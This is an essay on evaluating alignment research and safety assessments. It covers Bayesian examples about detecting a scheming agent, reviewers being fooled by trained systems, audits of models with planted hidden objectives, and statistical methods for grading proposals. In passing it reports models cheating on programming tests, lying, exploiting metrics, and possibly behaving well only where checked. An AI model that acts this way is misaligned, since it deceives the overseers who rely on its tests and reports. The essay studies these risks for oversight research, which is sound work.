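When someone argues that a future AI system will hide its goals, a grader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers, mathematicians and lawyers all practice this, and other people can point out their mistakes. The grader also has to judge whether the premises will be true of a system that doesn't exist yet. Experience with present systems may help, but nobody can tell the grader how much until that system exists. Agreement with colleagues, such as the LMCA raters reached, can't replace that feedback.

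Some arguments later become testable, as those about deceptive AI partly did, and people who graded them years ago could now check their judgments. This feedback is useful but selective in a new way, because it covers only claims that present systems can test. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, say the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Nobody has yet seen how well current approaches work for that.

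### Combining evidence about safety

Bowkis and colleagues think an overall safety assessment could be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may share an unstated assumption.

Suppose an assessor initially gives an agent a 50 percent chance of scheming, and ten studies then test that agent. Each study has an 80 percent chance of being reassuring if the agent is not scheming and a 40 percent chance if it is. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

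Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, each study has an 80 percent chance of giving a reassuring result even if the agent is scheming. The same ten results then leave a 9 percent chance of scheming. The risk is about 90 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any study. Adding more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce the risk.

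An assessor can learn about such shared assumptions only if some assessments turn out to be wrong and someone notices. A scheming system might behave well for a long time, so a year without incidents after its release doesn't settle whether the assessment was right. The assessor also sees few cases. Even if every failure were obvious, the assessor would need about 300 releases without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk per release was below 1 percent.

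In most sciences, poor individual judgment matters less because later work corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Experiments and then relativity forced them to abandon the idea. A similar error in a safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrected it.

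So far, companies have been able to correct many mistakes. Leike writes that several AI models in early 2025 cheated on programming tests or lied. By the end of the year, Anthropic's models and some of its competitors' did much better in automated audits. Researchers could see what was wrong by reading the models' outputs, and the models couldn't do enough damage to prevent another attempt. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies most strongly once researchers can't see what is wrong or models can do that much damage.

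### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

Leike has long been more optimistic about human graders. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he gives five reasons, one of which is that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he applies this claim to academic research, including alignment research.

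In a 2022 online discussion of his proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he distinguished two claims about how well people can evaluate alignment proposals. The stronger claim is that people will never accept a bad proposal, which he thought was unlikely to be true. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them.

The weak-to-strong study supports the idea that checking a method takes less effort than inventing it. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they had a numerical score, fresh datasets and methods that people could still understand. Checking can also be quick but inaccurate. Someone may read a safety assessment in much less time than it took to write and still miss an assumption that all its studies share.

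In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle that checking work is generally easier than producing it. He points out that it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. He thinks people believe checking is easy because they mostly notice problems for which it is. Reviewing a paper, for example, seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and almost nobody would feel qualified to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

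Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that nobody would feel qualified to write papers under that rule either. He also pointed out that we don't need to be able to check every possible program, because we can send back a confusing one and ask for a clearer one. A flaw is also usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. In a contest where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone pointed it out.

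Wentworth answered that if some flaws were hard to recognise even when pointed out, we would seldom know about them. Christiano suggested looking in fields where the truth eventually comes out. If experts disagree about whether software has a security hole, someone can settle it by breaking in. This is a sensible test, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks are a good example. Conference reviewers missed the flaws, but anyone could confirm them by running the code.

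Christiano's point is more useful for rejecting work than for approving it. Confirming one flaw is easy, but confirming that none remain is much harder, as another participant in the discussion objected. A company deciding whether to release a system needs to judge whether any flaws remain. Failing to find a flaw is informative only if the people looking would probably have found one if there were one, and their record on similar cases is the best evidence of that.

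Wentworth's other objection, made in the discussion of Leike's proposal, was that training AI systems to produce ideas that look promising to human reviewers also rewards ideas that fool the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues develop this argument. They expect errors in AI research to concentrate where human judgment is weakest, because training removes the errors that reviewers catch.

Suppose an AI agent's papers contain 50 easy errors, which a reviewer catches 90 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which the reviewer catches 10 percent of the time. The reviewer finds 50 of the 100. Now suppose training removes exactly the kinds of error the reviewer found, leaving 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones. An equally good reviewer would catch only 9 of the remaining 50, or 18 percent. The research contains half as many errors, but the review has become a much weaker safeguard. If training also teaches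 the agent to make errors look convincing, the catch rate could fall further. A reviewer who finds fewer errors could easily conclude that almost none are left.

This is a serious problem for reviewers who learned their skill on human papers. It is less of a problem for an agent that learns from experimental results, although the tricks in the weak-to-strong study show that such an agent can exploit a metric instead. The problem also depends on how the developer trains the agent. One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested training AI systems to imitate human alignment research, which would avoid directly rewarding them for persuading a reviewer.

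Christiano thought alignment research lay between mathematics, where checking is much easier than producing, and fields that depend on complicated judgments. Wentworth agreed that ease of evaluation varies, but thought evaluation was easy only where researchers had precise formulations of what they were studying, which alignment mostly lacks. The six tasks fit both descriptions. Checking a formal proof is close to mathematics, while an overall safety assessment involves several judgments that have no precise formulation.

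Expertise in evaluation can also take a lot of effort to build. In the same discussion, Wei Dai gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good encryption system, largely by discovering how such systems fail. Evaluating a new design may now be easier than producing one, but only because of that earlier work. Alignment researchers have had much less opportunity to learn from failures.

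In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth compares people who delegate alignment research to a client who hires an expert without understanding the work. If the client can't tell that the result is wrong, asking for improvements won't fix it. In a review below the essay, a reviewer disagrees, arguing that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise someone who really solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. That is a good reason to think people can evaluate some alignment work, but people can also be convinced of a wrong solution.

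### Using checkable work to help with the rest

Carlsmith hopes that AI agents will do large amounts of research that experiments can check, and that some of it will improve the evaluation of everything else. He doesn't claim that people are already good at judging conceptual research.

Evaluators normally lack prompt, clear feedback, but researchers could provide it by testing evaluation methods on questions where someone already knows the answer. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from an AI model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, reach the correct results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether AI assistance helps.

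A second approach is to judge the process that produced the work. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' record and how well it was reviewed. With AI systems, researchers can study how behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. If they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Good results would be some evidence that the model can also be trusted on level three, unless it is deliberately behaving well only where people can check.

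Both approaches depend on skill carrying over from a task with feedback to one without, and research on expertise gives reason for caution. Auditors who can check accounts receivable may be poor at detecting fraud, and those two tasks look more alike than string theory and AI safety do. Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection about training AI agents. An agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests learns about those tests, so its judgments of honesty can be no better than the tests. Researchers also can't directly measure whether the skill has transferred to a task they can't grade.

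Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder in philosophy and in thinking about the future, where experts agree on fewer answers. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers will mainly take empirical work. But he says that showing such a system is safe is partly a conceptual task, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. His plan therefore reduces unchecked judgment but doesn't remove it from the safety assessment.

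The two sides want many of the same experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing oversight methods on finished research that the AI system hasn't seen, and on questions that only specialists find easy. The two sides differ mainly in how confident they are that the results will carry over to the hardest judgments.

### Deliberately misaligned models

Safety assessors can get some feedback without waiting for a real disaster. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and ask other people to find it. Carlsmith cites 2025 work by Samuel Marks and colleagues that tested whether different auditing techniques could detect such objectives. The people who trained the model know its objective, so investigators can learn within days whether their answer was right. If researchers include some ordinary models, investigators also learn how often they raise false alarms.

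This satisfies several conditions that real safety assessments don't. One person could investigate dozens of models, see how each one turned out whether they had approved or rejected it, and learn which warning signs are reliable. An assessor with a good record on such models would deserve more trust than one with no record.

Bowkis and colleagues still count these experiments as alignment proxies. People choose what to hide, as they do when they plant errors in papers, and a goal that arises by accident might leave different signs. The models are also weaker than the systems that cause the most concern. Misaligned models today often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, but a more capable one might do neither. Someone therefore has to judge how well a success on the test model would carry over to the next system, and the experiment can't provide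 feedback on that judgment.

The experiments are most informative when an auditing technique fails. If it misses an objective that researchers planted in a fairly weak model, they have little reason to rely on it for a stronger one. A success is some evidence that the technique works, but it could still miss a kind of misalignment that nobody thought to plant.

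## Methods for better grading when the right answer is unknown

An organisation that can't tell its graders whether they were right can still change how they grade. Most methods come from fields where researchers could check the results, such as hiring, school exams and engineering risk, so success there is only indirect evidence that a method will work for alignment research.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

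People who read a proposal straight through tend to form an overall impression early, which then shapes how they interpret the rest. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to delay that impression. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the protocol for business decisions.

Before judging any option, the decision makers choose a few attributes that matter. Each person rates every attribute independently, using only the evidence about that attribute. They discuss the option as a whole only after completing all the ratings, unless they find something decisive, such as accounting fraud. For repeated decisions, they express the ratings as percentiles. One venture capital firm keeps a list of founders it has met and asks whether a new founder's technical skills rank with the best of them or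 in the second quartile.

The evidence for the protocol comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers replace their general impressions of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the general impressions had, and combining that average with an intuitive rating made after scoring the traits gave the best predictions. Dozens of later studies found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions. But Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony report no trial of the protocol itself, and they expect that its effects at the venture capital firm won't be measurable for years.

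They advise against fixed weights, partly because executives dislike formulas that leave no room for intuition. Avoiding fixed weights may reduce accuracy, since even equal-weight formulas often combine facts better than experts do. The army result suggests a compromise in which graders calculate the average, then give an overall rating, and record both.

Scoring each attribute separately should help most with the problem Pier and colleagues found among NIH reviewers, who had no common way of turning strengths and weaknesses into a grade. Separate scores would improve agreement, but would improve accuracy only if the attributes predict good research.

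### Ranking by comparing pairs

In comparative judgment, judges see two items at a time and pick the better one. A harsh judge and a lenient one can therefore give the same answer. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength s:

probability that i beats j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose 15 judges compare three proposals in every pairing. A beats B 10 times and C 12 times, and B beats C 10 times, so A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8. To find the strengths, a program starts with a guess and repeatedly updates it:

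new s_i = wins of i / Σ [comparisons of i with j / (s_i + s_j)]

If every strength starts at 1, the first round raises A's to 22/(15/2 + 15/2), or 1.47, leaves B's at 1 and lowers C's to 0.53. After more rounds, the strengths settle at a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, which matches the judges' choices exactly. For example, A's expected share of wins against B is 4/(4 + 2), or 10 of 15 comparisons.

The model can also estimate the odds for pairs that nobody has compared. If A is favored over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 2 to 1, the model implies that A would be favored over C by 4 to 1. This works only if judges use a single scale. If most of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pairing draws attention to a different virtue, no set of strengths can describe their preferences.

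Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. They recommend collecting about ten comparisons per item, or about 300 for a batch of 30 proposals.

Users of the method have disagreed about how reliable its scores are. The most common measure estimates reliability from the scores and their standard errors:

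scale separation reliability = (variance of scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of scores

Some software saves effort by pairing items that earlier comparisons suggest are similar in quality. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that this can produce reliability above 0.8 from random data. An item that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired mostly with other early winners, and seldom with the early losers that might beat it. As a result, the model overestimates how much the items differ.

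The same thing seems to happen with real judges. Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* studied 150 English exam essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing, but the scores from random pairing correlated better with pupils' other English results. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the team behind one adaptive system later developed a fix. But according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive pairing may also put items in the wrong order, and current statistical corrections don't prevent this.

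The usual measure is more trustworthy when pairs are random. Kinnear and colleagues checked it by splitting the judges into two groups and correlating their scores. The two groups' scores correlated above 0.7 in 32 of the 35 cases where the measure was above 0.8 for one group.

Benton and Gallacher also tested whether seeing two essays together makes people better judges. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay in the ordinary way. They turned these marks into artificial comparisons, counting the essay an examiner had marked higher as the winner. The resulting scores predicted pupils' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. The benefit of comparisons therefore came from collecting many judgments and adjusting for differences between judges. Real comparisons took about as much time as marking each essay three times, but predicted those results only as well as marking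 it twice. The study used one exam question, but it gives a small grading team little reason to prefer comparisons to ordinary scores.

AI models make comparisons cheap. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare every pair of proposals in each application round at a neutron research facility. Each comparison cost $0.0046, so comparing all 435 pairs in a batch of 30 would cost about $2. The model's rankings correlated with those of human reviewers at roughly 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the round. But among accepted proposals, neither ranking clearly separated those that led to publications from those that led to none, so the model's agreement with reviewers was not evidence that either could predict results.

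### Weighting judges by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each unknown quantity, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

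The model then calculates two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the expert's stated probabilities were right. Information measures how narrowly the expert concentrates those probabilities. An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

or is zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's ranges contain eight of the true values and the second's contain four, with the true values evenly split above and below each expert's medians. Their statistical accuracy scores are about 0.83 and 0.002. The second expert would need an information score more than 400 times higher to get the same weight, and information scores usually differ far less than that, so in practice the model gives little or no weight to very overconfident experts.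 Such experts are common. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

The quantities a panel is asked to estimate seldom become known, so Colson and Cooke tested the model on its own test questions. They set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and scored the panel on the rest. Panels weighted this way had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended this to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), and the weighted panels did better in 42. They did better because they were more informative, although their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equally weighted panels.

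Much of the improvement in point forecasts comes from asking experts for ranges. When Cooke and colleagues averaged experts' medians, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with the weighted panel. Weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12 percent compared with equal weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

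Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both evaluations. Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results, and one analysis of 40 studies found no significant advantage for weighting. Those tests left out one question at a time, which Cooke says is unfair to the weighted panel, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for that very question. The objection is sound, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing. Even then, success on held-out test questions wouldn't show that the weights suit questions of a different kind.

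### Test questions for alignment graders

Researchers could write several kinds of test question for people who grade alignment work.

| Test question | Skill it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Does this proposal contain a planted flaw? | Finding errors without raising false alarms | Judging whether a sound project is worth doing |
| What did this unpublished experiment find? | Predicting results | Judging whether the measure tracks alignment |
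| Does this model have a planted objective? | Interpreting audits | Recognising misalignment that nobody planned |
| Will another laboratory reproduce this finding within a year? | Recognising robust results | Judging how much the finding matters |

Organisers need to mix in unaltered proposals and ordinary models to count false alarms, and to use results that graders can't find online.

Planting flaws needn't take much work. Biswas and colleagues had a language model edit the source files of published papers, and software checked that each altered paper still compiled. A second model then judged whether a review had identified the flaw. In this test, a single prompt caught about two-thirds as many flaws as their AI review system. The same papers could be used to test people, though someone should first check by hand that the planted flaws are real.

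The panels in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies each answered 7 to 17 test questions. That is enough to expose severe overconfidence but not to rank graders of similar skill. Reliably distinguishing a grader who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent would take about 350 yes-or-no questions per grader. A small funder should therefore use test questions to find serious weaknesses and otherwise weight graders equally.

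Graders could also learn from the answers, though they may need regular practice, since the benefits of training in the *BMJ* experiment disappeared within six months.

### AI assistance for reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of AI assistance for reviewers at the ICLR 2025 conference. The trial randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of the selected reviews, an AI system could send the reviewer private suggestions. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, but did not add criticisms of its own.

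Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't measure the average effect of offering feedback. The feedback made no significant difference to acceptance rates or to average changes in scores.

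Thakkar and colleagues measured whether reviews became clearer and whether authors and reviewers wrote more to each other. They did not test whether the criticisms were correct or whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more. A trial could measure accuracy by planting flaws in some papers and counting how many reviewers find with and without help.

The AAAI pilot can't show whether AI reviews improved decisions, because it had no control group. Biswas and colleagues surveyed participants instead, and 54 percent of respondents called the AI reviews useful while 20 percent disagreed. Among committee members, 47 percent said the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49 percent said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The survey was voluntary, so these percentages may not represent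 everyone involved.

AI comments seem to carry some information about a paper's quality. Nguyen and colleagues paired weaker papers with stronger ones, as judged by four indirect measures of quality, and GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83 percent of pairs. But if every grader reads the same AI review before scoring, they may all repeat its mistakes, so graders should record their own scores before reading it.

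### Drawing lots near the cutoff

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and accept any that clearly stand out, then the funder draws lots among the rest. The case for this is that a small difference in scores is weak evidence of a difference in quality. Suppose proposals' true quality has a standard deviation of one point, and two reviews of the same proposal correlate at 0.2. If two proposals' average scores from three reviews differ by a quarter of a point, the higher-scoring one is better only about 54 percent of the time. If they differ by three points, it is better about 89 percent of the time. Choosing by lottery therefore sacrifices little quality when scores are close, but much more when they are far apart.

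The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for one of its grant schemes, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots to break ties. Applicants' opinions of lotteries are easier to study than any effect on research, which takes years to appear. The theoretical case for lotteries is therefore stronger than the evidence from funders who use them.

A funder could instead collect more reviews of the borderline proposals. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) recommends this for conferences, using AI comparisons to identify the borderline papers. In the example above, three more reviews would raise the reliability of the average score from 0.43 to 0.60, which may be worth the cost for a large grant.

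A lottery also shows what difference a grant makes, because only luck separates the winners from the losers. The funder can compare higher-scoring winners with lower-scoring ones to see whether the scores predicted how well they did. A small funder would have to pool many rounds to learn much from either comparison.

### A procedure for thirty proposals

Suppose a funder has 30 alignment proposals, six graders and enough money for ten projects of similar cost. It could combine these methods as follows.

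1. Before anyone reads the proposals, the funder chooses four or five attributes, such as the importance of the question and the soundness of the method. It describes what a low, middling and high score on each one means, and lists any faults that would rule a proposal out. Studies of hiring support scoring attributes separately, but the choice of attributes for alignment research is a matter of judgment.

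2. Each grader answers 10 to 15 test questions about planted flaws and unpublished results, giving ranges where the answer is a number. The funder replaces anyone who misses nearly everything or is severely overconfident, and gives the others equal weight. Cooke's method has a good record on technical quantities, but using it to screen alignment graders is an inference.

3. The funder hides applicants' names and randomly assigns three graders to each proposal, so each grader reads 15. Graders score one attribute across all their proposals before starting the next. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper supports hiding names. The order of scoring is an inference from the way early impressions spread to later judgments.

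4. The funder adjusts for each grader's harshness and averages the scores with equal weights. Graders then add an overall rating, which the funder records separately. Comparisons of experts with formulas support the averaging, and the exam study supports the adjustment. The army interviews give some support for adding an overall rating at the end.

5. An AI system looks for errors and misreadings after the graders have submitted their scores. Graders whose scores differ widely also discuss the proposal in pairs. They may change a score only if they write down a reason, and the funder keeps the original. Tests with planted flaws show that AI systems can find errors, but the trials haven't shown that this improves decisions. TASTE offers only weak evidence for pair discussion.

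6. The funder accepts the six highest-scoring proposals, rejects the lowest 14 and draws lots for the other four grants among the ten in between. If the scores show a clear gap somewhere else, it should move these boundaries. Studies of reviewer agreement support treating close scores as nearly equal, but the size of the middle group is a guess.

7. Before the projects start, graders give probabilities for specific results, such as whether a method will still work on a newer model after a year. The funder later scores these forecasts and follows up rejected projects that went ahead elsewhere. Forecasting tournaments show that such scores can identify people with lasting skill at prediction. Using those scores to decide whose opinion to trust about a project's value for safety is an inference.
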